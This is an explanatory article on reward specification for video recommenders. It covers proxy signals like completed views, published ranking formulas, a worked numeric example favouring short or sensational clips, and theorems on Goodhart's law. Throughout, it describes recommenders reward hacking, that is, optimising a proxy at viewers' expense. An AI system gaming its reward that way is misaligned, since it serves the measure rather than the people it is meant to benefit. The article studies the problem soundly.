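# Reward specification in reinforcement learning: how rewarding completed views can favour short or sensational videos

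## What a reward function is and how a video recommender uses one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. After each action, the system receives a number called the reward, and over many rounds it comes to favour the actions that lead to the largest total reward. Researchers have used this method to train systems to play backgammon and Go and to control robots, and some video companies use it to train the software that picks the next clip.

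The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that gives the system a number for each outcome. People have to write that rule, a task called reward specification. This is hard because designers usually have a goal that they can't measure directly. A video service might want people to be glad they spent half an hour on it, but its servers only record that a clip played to the end. If the service rewards its recommender (the software that chooses videos) for every clip that plays to the end, the recommender will get better at finding such clips. Some of them will be good, but others will play to the end just because they are short or hold back the outcome until the last second.

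### A video feed as a learning problem

When a viewer opens a short-video app, the state is the information the system has on record, such as the viewer's past views and skips, the phone's language and the time of day. The action is the next video the system shows. The viewer might watch it, like it or swipe it away after two seconds, and the reward function turns that reaction into a number. The reaction also goes into the viewer's history, which creates a new state, and the system chooses again. The policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training changes the policy but not the reward function, which stays as the designers wrote it.

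Training aims at a high return, the sum of the rewards over a session or a longer period. Take the simplest reward, 1 for a video that the viewer watches to the end and 0 for any other. If the viewer sees five videos and finishes the first, third and fourth, the return is 3. Designers often count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

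With γ = 0.9, the same session comes to 1 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.54. With γ = 0, only the next video counts, so that video's effect on the rest of the session makes no difference to the total.

Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. It assumes that the state holds everything relevant to what happens next. This is unlikely to hold fully for a video feed, because logs leave out facts such as whether the viewer's bus is about to arrive, but published systems use the set-up anyway. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) applies it to a short-video session. The state is the user's features and interaction history, and the action is a whole list of items rather than a single video. Clicks, likes and comments give an immediate reward, and a further reward at the end of the session depends on how often the user returns to the app.

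A recommender of this kind gets feedback only on the videos it shows, so it has to show some whose reward it cannot yet predict. TikTok (2023) says its feed similarly includes an occasional video outside a user's apparent interests, partly to give the company a better sense of what is popular.

### Why platforms reward behaviour

The intended goal is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. An internal TikTok document that reached the New York Times in 2021 listed four such goals: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". Kelley Cotter, who studies social media algorithms, points out in Fortune (2025) that TikTok cannot practically ask people on every visit whether they value the experience. The company instead uses likes, comments, shares, follows and time spent on a video. Each can serve as a proxy reward, a measurable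 reward used in place of the intended goal.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a second reason in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A company may care about advertising revenue or whether users keep coming back, but it has no good way to connect these long-term results to the choice of one post for one person at one moment. Engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares, gives feedback on every post in the feed. Surveys reach each viewer only occasionally and ratings depend on viewers choosing to give them, but a platform can record watch time for every video that starts to play, including those nobody has an opinion about.

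There is also a commercial reason. According to another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention that they can sell to advertisers. To that extent, watch time is close to what the company wants, but the company's goal differs from the viewer's.

Passive behaviour seems to count for a great deal on TikTok. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues note in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* that the feed starts by drawing inferences from implicit signals such as watch time, while other networks start by asking new users whom they want to follow. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok users, found that later recommendations changed little after a like or a share, contrary to what most users expect. Likes may still carry some weight, since the result shows only that a single like hardly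 changes the feed. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran 100 automated accounts on the app and concluded that watch time mattered most, according to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm*. TikTok objected that bots do not behave like people with diverse interests. This is a fair objection to how narrow the bots' feeds became, but a weaker one to the finding that the feed responds to watch time.

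### Three measures of a view

A recommender has several ways to measure how much of a video someone watched. A completed view, in which the viewer watches the video to its end, counts as 1, and any other view counts as 0. The completion ratio is the time watched divided by the video's length. Watch time is the number of seconds watched.

Suppose a viewer finishes a 20-second clip of a dog falling off a sofa. The viewer then watches half of a three-minute video on mending a tap, learns which washer to buy and leaves.

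| Measure | Dog clip (20 seconds, finished) | Tap video (180 seconds, left after 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed view | 1 | 0 |
| Completion ratio | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Watch time | 20 seconds | 90 seconds |

The dog video scores higher on completed views, but the tap-repair video scores more than four times as high on watch time, so the choice of measure alone can change which video ranks higher. None of the three measures shows whether the viewer can now mend the tap.

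The definitions also leave smaller decisions to the designers. If a clip loops and the viewer watches it twice, the completion ratio is 2 unless the designers cap it at 1. In Narayanan's description of YouTube's ranking, a suggested video that nobody clicks has a watch time of zero, and one that a viewer abandons after a minute has a watch time of one minute. In a feed where each video starts without a click, even one that the viewer swipes away at once gets a second or two of watch time.

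### From the goal to the videos on the screen

Designers turn a goal into a working video feed in four stages. They choose a proxy for the goal, express the proxy as a reward formula, train a policy on the formula, and let the policy pick videos. Part of the original goal can be lost at each stage.

The proxy leaves out anything the logs don't record. The record of a session looks the same whether the viewer learned something, came to believe something false, or later regretted staying up to watch.

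To turn the proxy into a formula, designers must make choices that the goal does not determine. They must decide whether a view that stops at the credits, 95% of the way through, is complete, how many seconds of watching a share should count for, and how steeply γ should discount future rewards. Two teams could agree on the goal and on which behaviour to record, and still write formulas that rank the same videos differently.

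Training becomes less accurate because the system learns from reactions to videos that an earlier version of it selected, but has to evaluate many others that hardly anyone has seen. *A Model-based Multi-Agent Personalized Short-Video Recommender System* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats this sample selection bias as a central problem for industrial recommenders and presents a method designed partly to reduce it.

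Recommenders usually apply further rules to the policy's choices before showing videos, and these rules can account for some of what the reward left out. TikTok's undated *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system* describes a check that replaces videos too similar to one another, and a rule that keeps videos from accounts of users under 16 out of the feed. But the available videos also change as creators notice what spreads and make more of it, so a policy that looked harmless on last year's uploads may have to choose from a rather different set this year.

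### A wrong reward and a failure to learn

If the people who run the feed dislike what it shows, there are two possible causes, and they need opposite fixes.

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function and the intended goal. A recommender with a misspecified reward may still learn to earn that reward well. For example, if it is rewarded only for completed views, it may fill the feed with eight-second clips. Nearly every clip plays to the end, so the reward is high, but viewers close the app feeling that they have wasted an hour. If the recommender fails to learn, the logs contain few completed views, because it keeps offering things like forty-minute lectures to people who leave after ten seconds.

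When a recommender disappoints its designers, they can first check how much reward it earns. If it earns less than other policies do, the system has not learned its task, and more data or a better model should help. If the reward is high and the designers are still unhappy, they specified the wrong goal, and a better model may make matters worse by achieving that goal more fully. Both faults can occur together, and a bad reward function can go unnoticed for a long time if the model is too weak to find the videos that exploit it.

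Reward hacking means gaining more proxy reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal, or harms it. It does not require cunning. A recommender that moves towards shorter clips because they have brought in more reward is hacking its reward if viewers get nothing from the change. Economists call a closely related problem Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

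### Most feeds add up predictions

A typical feed uses machine-learning models to predict several things a viewer might do with a video. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the videos with the highest totals at the top. Much of what people call "the algorithm" works this way and is not reinforcement learning in the full sense.

The best-known example comes from that internal TikTok document, which had the title "TikTok Algo 101" and which the New York Times reported on in December 2021. A TikTok spokesperson confirmed that it was authentic and said that it was meant for less technical employees. Gizmodo printed the formula:

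P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P probably stands for a predicted probability, E for an expected amount and V for the value the company places on the behaviour. Gizmodo took "playtime" to mean the length of the video, while Popular Science described it as time spent on a clip. The second reading makes more sense, because the company already knows each video's length and doesn't need to estimate it.

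An invented example shows how much the score depends on the values. Suppose a video has a predicted 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment, 12 seconds of expected play time and a 90% chance of being played at all. If the values are 10 for a like, 20 for a comment, 0.2 for each second of play time and 1 for a play, the score is 0.5 + 0.2 + 2.4 + 0.9 = 4.0, and play time supplies more than half of it. If the value of a like rises to 50 and the predictions stay the same, likes contribute 2.5, slightly more than play time.

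That formula is now out of date, and the document itself called it "highly simplified", with a much more complicated equation in actual use. TikTok's later *Introduction*, the company's fullest account, describes the same logic without any weights but lists more predicted behaviours, including sharing, following the author, tapping the soundtrack, marking a video "Not Interested", finishing it, skipping it, and watching for a certain amount of time. The US version of the app has since changed hands. A joint venture formed in January 2026 was to license the algorithm from its Chinese owner, as Bizcommunity's *TikTok’s new owner puts app’s algorithm in the spotlight* explains, so the US version may come to differ from the one used elsewhere.

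Other companies have published more. Twitter released its formula, again a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* calls this a first for a major platform. X, Twitter's successor, released code in 2026 that covers fifteen actions, from replies to video views and dwell time (how long someone lingers on a post), according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, which lower a post's score.

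The proxy problem arises whichever method a company uses. A ranking formula in effect predicts the reward for one step, and the recommender lists the videos with the highest predictions first. If the reward leaves out something viewers care about, neither the ranking nor a reinforcement learner will take it into account.

### What a longer horizon adds

The two methods differ in whether they account for a video's later effects. A formula that scores each video by the immediate reaction to it would count a full viewing of the fifth gruesome clip in a row, but not that the clip then made the viewer put the phone down. A policy trained on the return can account for this, because the missing rewards after the fifth clip lower the total. Popular Science reports that TikTok's engineers expected users to grow bored with a single type of video and proposed a manual fix, a daily limit on videos with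 the same tag.

Some companies use reinforcement learning to recommend videos. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, which maximises long-term watch time subject to constraints on other behaviour such as sharing and downloading. The paper reports that the system beat other methods in live experiments and that Kuaishou launched it in full. Zhou and colleagues, whose system also maximises watch time, say that it serves hundreds of millions of users. Both reports come from the systems' developers, who count more watch time and more interactions as better performance.

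*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) uses a reward that is even less tied to individual videos. The reward depends on the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next, which the system tries to minimise. This signal is harder to learn from because it mostly arrives hours later and varies with the time of day and the user's usual activity, regardless of what the recommender did.

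Return visits are probably a closer proxy for "long-term user value" than completed views, but they are still a proxy, since people come back out of habit as well as satisfaction. A long horizon also includes later rewards, which a one-step formula leaves out. Those rewards depend partly on the viewer's habits, so a policy can in principle raise its return by changing the viewer, for instance by building up a taste for whatever is easiest to supply.

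### Where completed views fit in

No platform described here rewards completed views alone. They are usually one signal among several. The 2021 TikTok formula has no separate term for finishing a video, and in the later *Introduction* finishing is one prediction on a long list. In a 2023 post, TikTok called watching "a longer video from beginning to end" a strong indicator of interest and gave it more weight than a weak indicator, such as the viewer and creator living in the same country. But that sentence is about longer videos and doesn't compare finishing with a like or a share. TikTok's system also takes the video's length as an input. It could use the length to correct for short videos being easier to finish, or could just as well learn to favour short videos.

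The recommender that earns 1 for a completed view and 0 for everything else is therefore a simplification. It is useful because its reward depends only on whether a view is completed, so anyone can work out by hand what it will prefer.

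## A worked example: rewarding completed views

Suppose the recommender that earns reward only for completed views has just four videos to show. The videos, viewers and numbers below are fictional. Readers can use them to trace each effect to its cause, but not to estimate how large it is on a real platform.

Video A is a 10-second joke. Video B is a 60-second explainer on why bread goes stale. Video C, also 60 seconds long, is a sensational clip that shows a man stepping out onto a frozen lake and doesn't reveal what happens to him until the last moment. Video D is a 10-minute documentary.

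### From a leaving rate to a chance of completion

Each video has a leaving rate, r, which is the chance per second that a viewer who is still watching stops. A and B both have a rate of 0.01, so about 1% of the remaining viewers leave every second. C has a lower rate, 0.003, because people want to know whether the ice holds. D has a rate of 0.002. We assume for now that the rate stays the same throughout a video and that all viewers are alike.

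If 1% of viewers leave each second, 99% remain after one second and about 90.4% after ten (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times). In practice people can leave at any instant, and the formula for that case uses the constant e, about 2.718. For a video of length d:

chance of completion = e^(−rd)

For A this is e^(−0.1), or 0.905. The chance of completion depends only on the product of r and d, so a video six times as long needs a sixth of the leaving rate to have the same chance.

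The expected watch time comes from adding up the share of viewers who are still there at each moment of the video:

expected watch time = (1 − e^(−rd)) / r

For B this is 0.451 divided by 0.01, or 45.1 seconds. The last column of the table lists the assumed average score, out of 5, that viewers would give the time they spent on each video. The servers never record this score.

| Video | Length | Leaving rate per second | Chance of completion | Expected watch time | Assumed satisfaction |
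|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, joke | 10 s | 0.01 | 0.905 | 9.5 s | 3.0 |
| B, explainer | 60 s | 0.01 | 0.549 | 45.1 s | 4.2 |
| C, sensational clip | 60 s | 0.003 | 0.835 | 54.9 s | 2.4 |
| D, documentary | 600 s | 0.002 | 0.301 | 349 s | 4.5 |

Completed views rank the videos A, C, B, D. Watch time ranks them D, C, B, A, and satisfaction ranks them D, B, A, C. A recommender that learns from completed views will therefore put the two videos people value most at the bottom. Watch time correctly ranks D first, but it ranks C, the video people value least, second.

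Comparing A with B isolates the effect of length. Their viewers are equally likely to leave at any given second, so B's chance of completion is lower (0.549 versus 0.905) only because B is 50 seconds longer. Comparing B with C isolates the effect of sensationalism, because the two videos are the same length and differ only in how well they hold viewers. C could run for 200 seconds before its chance of completion fell to B's. This example assumes that withholding the outcome holds viewers this well, which only experiments can check.

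### One impression or a whole session

So far the comparison has been per impression, meaning one showing of one video to one viewer. On that basis A beats B by 0.905 to 0.549, or 1.65 to 1.

But a viewer with a fixed amount of time can watch many more jokes than explainers. The number of completions per second of watching is the chance of completion divided by the expected watch time, which simplifies to r / (e^(rd) − 1).

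| Video | Completions per impression | Completions per minute watched | Completions per hour watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.905 | 5.70 | 342 |
| B | 0.549 | 0.73 | 44 |
| C | 0.835 | 0.91 | 55 |
| D | 0.301 | 0.05 | 3 |

A now beats B by about 7.8 to 1. Making B better would hardly help, because it lasts 60 seconds and can get at most one completion per minute, even if every viewer watches to the end. D can get at most one every ten minutes. In a session of fixed length, the number of completed views therefore depends mainly on how short the videos are.

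A's advantage depends on what ends the session. If viewers stop after a fixed number of videos, each video takes one place whatever its length, and the advantage stays at 1.65 to 1. If they stop when their time runs out, it is 7.8 to 1. A two-second pause between videos would lower that to about 6.7 to 1, because a feed of jokes has more pauses in the same time. *Time-Constrained Recommendations* (2025), which treats a shopper's limited time as a budget, notes that relatively few recommenders based on reinforcement learning account for such limits.

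How designers discount later rewards matters for the same reason. If the discount factor γ applies once per video, a feed of jokes and a feed of explainers lose value at the same rate per video, and the ratio stays at 1.65 for any γ below 1. If the discount depends on elapsed time, the jokes regain their advantage because viewers complete them sooner. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a recommender tested on YouTube that discounted by elapsed time. It multiplied a later reward by γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c), where t₁ and t₂ are the times of two visits and c sets the time scale. Its designers chose this because visits to the home page can be any distance apart. They rewarded engagement over many days rather than completed views, but the same choice within a session would change what a completed-view recommender learns.

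An hour spent watching jokes adds as much watch time as an hour spent watching documentaries, so D's lead per impression, 349 seconds against 9.5, disappears when the session has a fixed length. A policy can raise total watch time over a session only by cutting the gaps between videos or by getting the viewer to stay longer.

### Repairs on paper

An obvious fix is to reward the completion ratio, so that someone who watches 50 seconds of B gives the recommender a reward of 0.83 instead of 0. Another is to multiply the reward for each completed view by the video's length, so that finishing a documentary counts sixty times as much as finishing a joke.

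| Video | Completion ratio, per impression | Completion ratio, per minute watched | Completed view × length, per impression | Completed view × length, per minute watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 57.0 |
| B | 0.75 | 1.0 | 32.9 | 43.8 |
| C | 0.92 | 1.0 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.1 | 180.7 | 31.0 |

Per impression, the completion ratio ranks the videos in the same order as completed views: A, C, B, D. It narrows the gap between A and B from 1.65:1 to 1.27:1. Over a fixed session, however, it is an even cruder measure than completed views, because every second spent on a video of length d adds 1/d to the total, however many people finish it. An hour of 60-second videos earns 60 points whether they are explainers or clips of men on frozen lakes, and an hour of ten-second jokes earns 360.

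Multiplying by length gives the same order per impression as watch time, with D first and A last. Over a fixed session, the order returns to A, C, B, D, because the total is now the number of seconds in completed videos and a feed of jokes wastes the fewest seconds on videos that people abandon. The length bias is much smaller than before, at 1.3 to 1 between A and B, but C still ranks above B.

A more careful method compares each view only with views of videos of similar length. Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *DVR*, proposed a score called Watch Time Gain after finding that watch time on WeChat favoured long videos and the percentage watched favoured short ones. They sort videos into groups of nearly equal length, subtract the group's average watch time from each view's watch time, and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely watch times vary. A joke is then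 scored against other short videos, and the documentary no longer gets a higher score just for being long.

B and C fall into the same group. If the group contains equal numbers of views of each, its average watch time is 50.0 seconds and its standard deviation is 17.8. On average, B then scores −0.28 and C, the sensational clip, scores +0.28. C still scores higher even though the method works as designed.

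No other correction for length can do better, because at every second after the start, a larger share of C's viewers than of B's are still watching. Any score that rises with watch time and otherwise depends only on length will therefore give C the higher average. A designer could put B ahead by subtracting points for longer watching, but that rule would rank a dull 60-second video above both.

To put B above C, the designers need some information other than length and watch time. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about YouTube Shorts. Of three people who watch a long video to the end, one may scroll on, another may press like and the third may press dislike, but a record of consumption alone would be the same for all three. The paper's model separates how much people watch from whether they react well or badly, using likes, dislikes and satisfaction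 surveys. The part that measures consumption stayed roughly flat across videos of different lengths, so the length repair worked. It was also about the same for views that ended in a like and views that ended in a dislike. These results come from the developers' analysis of their own system, but they are consistent with the comparison of B and C.

Even a perfect record of satisfaction can favour short videos if the scores are combined badly. Suppose the company could read each viewer's score and added the scores up, one per video. A minute of jokes contains about 6.3 views at 3.0 points each, or 18.9 points, while a minute of explainers gets 5.6 points and a minute of documentary gets 0.8. The short video scores highest again, this time because the total counts each video once, whatever its length, although the scores describe how people felt about their time. Weighting each score by the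 seconds watched removes the problem.

### When the leaving rate changes during a video

A constant leaving rate is convenient, and at least one company has tried it on real data. *SWaT* (Yang, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024), a study by Meta staff and interns, compares a model in which a viewer has the same chance of watching each further second with one in which that chance varies over the course of the video. On more than 15 billion views from a short-video platform, the correlation between predicted and actual watch time was 0.5754 for the constant version and 0.5756 for the varying one. The team dropped the constant version because it did worse on other measures, which the paper doesn't name. The similar correlations are weaker support for a constant rate than they look, because a model can give higher predictions for views that turn out longer while being wrong about when people leave.

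Other data show that people leave at particular moments. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network*, looked at three videos on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu. Viewers of a cooking video mostly left early or finished it. A beauty video had a third group, who replayed it, and viewers of a film compilation tended to leave at the breaks between scenes. Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, model the viewer as first deciding whether to skip, then how long to watch. Their predicted watch times have a peak at the video's full length, which represents the viewers who finish it.

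The formula for completion survives this with one change. If the leaving rate at second t is h(t), then:

chance of completion = e^(−H), where H is the total of h(t) from the start of the video to its end

*Converging Work-Talk Patterns in Online Task-Oriented Communities* (2014) uses the same formula for software developers who gradually leave online projects. When the rate is constant, H is r times d.

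If viewers of both A and B instead leave at 4% a second for the first ten seconds and 0.4% a second after that, B keeps its 0.549 chance of completion, because H is still 0.6. A's chance falls to 0.670, because the whole joke plays while people are still deciding whether to stay. A's advantage per impression shrinks from 1.65 to 1.22, but A still leads by 5.7 to 1 per minute watched. The effect of length on a single impression depends heavily on when people leave, but the effect on a session depends on it much less, because most of that effect comes from how many videos fit into the time.

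*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that 21% of the interactions it studied had no watch time. If 21% of viewers skip each of the four videos instantly, every video's chance of completion falls by the same proportion, so the ratios between them don't change.

The same study recorded some views longer than the video, which happens when a clip loops. Yang and colleagues allow for any number of replays. In the extreme case, viewers leave at the same 1% a second however often the clip has played, so they spend an average of 100 seconds on either A or B. If the company counts every loop as a completed view, A earns 9.5 per impression and B earns 1.2. The ratio is again 7.8 to 1, because a looping clip fills a viewer's time just as a feed of equally short clips does. Real viewers surely tire of a joke sooner, but the example shows why it matters whether loops count.

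Timing matters most for C. If the clip shows at the 50th second what happened to the man, and viewers then leave at 10% a second during the closing shots, the chance of completion drops from 0.835 to 0.317, well below B's. Expected watch time falls by only three seconds, to 51.9. B would now rank above C on completed views but still below it on watch time. A creator paid for completed views therefore has a strong reason to move the outcome to the final second, while one paid for watch time has hardly any. The argument that no length correction can put B ahead doesn't apply to this version, because C no longer keeps more of its viewers than B at every moment.

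### Differences between viewers

Zhao and colleagues found that some Xiaohongshu users swipe past video after video until one interests them, while others patiently watch most of what they get. Suppose half of the viewers of A and B are picky, with a leaving rate of 0.018, and half are patient, with a rate of 0.002. The average rate is still 0.01. B's chance of completion rises from 0.549 to 0.613 because the patient half nearly always finish. A's chance barely changes. The joke's advantage falls to 1.48 to 1 per impression and 7.2 to 1 per minute watched.

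Mixing viewers also makes the overall leaving rate fall as the video goes on, even though each viewer's own rate stays the same. Picky viewers leave first, so by the end of B the average rate among those who remain is about 0.0064. *Modelling the Dropout Patterns of MOOC Learners* (2018) found a similar pattern in online courses, where the longer learners had been viewing, the longer they could be expected to continue. A falling rate in pooled data might mean that a video becomes more gripping, or just that the bored viewers have left.

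B is most likely to outrank C for viewers with a particular interest in its subject. Someone who bakes might leave the bread video at a rate of only 0.002, which makes the chance of completion 0.887, higher than C's 0.835. A recommender that predicts completions for each viewer would show B to that person first, without any correction for length. This viewer does watch B for longer, and here that behaviour matches what they value. The problem remains for everyone who would be glad to have seen B but finds C harder to leave.

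### A viewer who gives up on the app

In the calculations so far, the session continues whatever viewers think of the videos, but bad videos may drive some viewers away.

Suppose a viewer closes the app with probability q after each video. The session then lasts 1/q videos on average and yields e^(−rd)/q completed views. If B has a q of 5%, a feed of explainers lasts 20 videos and yields 11.0 completions. A feed of C yields more if its q is below 7.6%. If C drives away 10% of viewers after each video, it yields 8.4. A policy trained on the whole session will then choose B, even though its reward still counts only completed views. With γ = 0, the policy would still choose C.

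*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* tested a similar idea with simulated users. Each user started with 200 units of time and each item used 4, less a bonus that grew with the item's appeal, so satisfying items made the session last longer. A policy that considered only the immediate reward earned an average return of 166.3, against 159.2 for random choice. The best policy that planned for the whole session earned 174.6 and recommended items of clearly higher quality. The researchers had built the link between quality and session length into the simulation, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can exploit such a link, but it doesn't show that real viewers behave this way. In *RecSim* (2019), Ie, Hsu and colleagues present a platform for simulations of this sort and say they don't expect policies learned there to go into live systems.

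Dissatisfied people might also stay but watch less. A tutorial from the same project, RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019), describes "chocolate" items, which hold attention but lower satisfaction, and "kale" items, which do the reverse. The session has a fixed budget, and falling satisfaction reduces the time users spend on later items. In the four-video example, C's leaving rate would then rise as the viewer saw more clips like it. The rate would have to more than triple, from 0.003 to above 0.01, before C had fewer completions per impression than B.

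A long horizon reduces A's advantage less than C's. If people close the app after a certain number of bad videos, B earns more reward than A once A's q exceeds 8.2%. But 20 jokes take only about three minutes, and it seems more likely that people's patience depends on how long they watch than on how many videos they see. In that case, viewers of A would have to close the app 7.8 times as often per minute as viewers of B before B earned more reward.

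People also close an app because they have what they came for. Suppose the bread video answers the question so well that 10% of its viewers close the app and start baking, while C leaves people vaguely unsatisfied and only 5% stop. The feed of explainers then produces 5.5 completed views per session, and the feed of sensational clips produces 16.7. The log records a closed app the same way whether the viewer was fed up or satisfied, so a policy that learns to prevent one kind of exit will also learn to prevent the other.

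## What mathematics shows about optimising an imperfect reward

In the four-video example, a reward for completed views put the two videos people valued most at the bottom, but that could be an accident of the numbers chosen. Researchers have also studied the general case, in which a system optimises a measure that only partly matches the goal. They have proved results about when this goes wrong, how badly, and what limits the damage, though these results depend heavily on the assumptions.

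### Goodhart's law as a selection effect

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) quotes his observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Part of this collapse happens even when nobody games the measure, because someone picks from the top of a noisy list.

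Suppose each video's proxy score has two parts:

proxy = value + error

Value and error are independent, so neither gives any information about the other. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a video has a proxy score of 4, its value and error add up to 4. Each accounts for half of that on average because they have the same distribution, so the video's expected value is 2. More generally, value's expected share of the score is its variance (the square of the standard deviation) divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error had four times the variance of the value, that share would be a fifth.

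A company that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 such videos gets one with a score of about 4.6 and a value of about 2.3, while the most valuable video on the list has a value of about 3.2. With a million videos, the pick has a score of about 6.9 and a value of about 3.4, while the most valuable has a value of about 4.9. In both cases, the score overstates the chosen video's value, which is about 30% below that of the best video. But choosing from a longer list still gives the company a better video.

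### Large errors and errors that depend on value

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the benefit of selecting videos by an imperfect score depends on how often the score's error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a high value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, so huge values occur far more often than under a bell curve. They prove that if the error is independent of a video's true value and meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the company raises the score a video needs, the average value of the videos that pass returns to the average for all videos.

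This happens because a very high score then almost always comes from one enormous error rather than from a good value combined with a moderate error. A rare counting fault has a similar effect. Suppose a fault adds 20 points to the proxy for 100 out of 100,000 videos like those above, regardless of each video's value.

| Videos selected by proxy score | Average value |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.23 |
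| Top 1% | 1.72 |
| Top 0.1% | 0 |

Being more selective helps at first, but the top 0.1% consists of exactly the 100 faulty videos, which are no better than videos chosen at random.

Kwa and colleagues also prove the opposite result for independent errors with very light tails. In that case, if value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected videos grows without limit as the required score rises.

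A completed view is always 0 or 1, so a single showing can't produce an enormous score, as it could if the reward were watch time with unlimited loops. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap can misrepresent the goal. For example, a capped reward would give a share-trading agent no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

The assumption that error is independent of value is harder to defend for videos. In the four-video example, the sensational clip C gets extra completions by withholding the outcome, and it is also the video people value least. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error occurs only for items of middling value. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of value, but the highest-scoring items are still middling ones, however strict the selection.

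*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and constructs a case in which the error tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Maximising the proxy then minimises the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the cases studied so far, in which optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows relative to the goal's.

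*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad family of methods with a single setting for how hard they optimise, the true reward can switch between rising and falling at most once as that setting increases. If it rises and then falls, there is one best setting, but the theorem doesn't give its value. Finding it requires some measurement of the true reward.

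### Goals with parts that the reward leaves out

So far the error has been a random number. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies errors that arise because the reward includes only some of the things people want.

In the model, the world has several attributes, and people are better off when any of them rises. The attributes share limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. Designers give the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The system then keeps raising the proxy's value for as long as it can.

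Suppose a creator has 12 hours to make a video and divides them between holding viewers to the end, checking facts and making the video useful. For simplicity, the video's value is the product of the hours spent on each task, so a video with no fact-checking is worth nothing. Completion depends only on the hours spent holding viewers, and the recommender gradually favours creators who spend more time on that.

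| Hours on completion | Hours on accuracy | Hours on usefulness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The completion reward improves the videos at first, because a careful explanation that nobody watches to the end does little good. After the fourth hour, the loss of accuracy and usefulness from each extra hour outweighs the gain.

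Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. That can still leave people better off. To guarantee a bad outcome, the model needs two further conditions:

- Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it takes, the more of it there is (along with some technical conditions).
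- At least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough.

A company can act on the second condition. If a rule outside the reward makes creators spend at least 2.5 hours on accuracy and 2.5 hours on usefulness, they can spend at most 7 hours on completion. The video's value is then 44, still above the original 30. If the minimum is only one hour for each, the value falls to 10.

When both conditions hold, a better optimiser doesn't prevent the loss, because the theorem covers any method that eventually maximises the proxy. The theorem is less informative about a feed where better editing could still make a video both more gripping and more accurate.

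Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applied the model to a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and in each case people eventually ended up worse off than at the start.

One of the two proposed remedies is to stop the system from changing anything the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But someone has to list everything that must stay the same, which is much of what made the reward hard to write. In the 12-hour example, the remedy also means the creator can put more hours into completion only if there are hours to spare.

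The other remedy is to review the proxy regularly. At the start of the example, an extra hour on completion is worth about 30 points and an extra hour on accuracy is worth 5.5, so the company should reward completion. At four hours each, an extra hour on completion, accuracy or usefulness is worth the same, and the company should stop rewarding completion. If time on completion reaches eight hours, an extra hour on accuracy or usefulness is worth four times as much as one on completion, so the company should reward those instead.

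This works only if the system doesn't waste resources. Otherwise, it could ruin accuracy between two reviews for a tiny gain in completion. The system must also change things slowly enough for people to react. If we can't assume that it avoids waste, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once.

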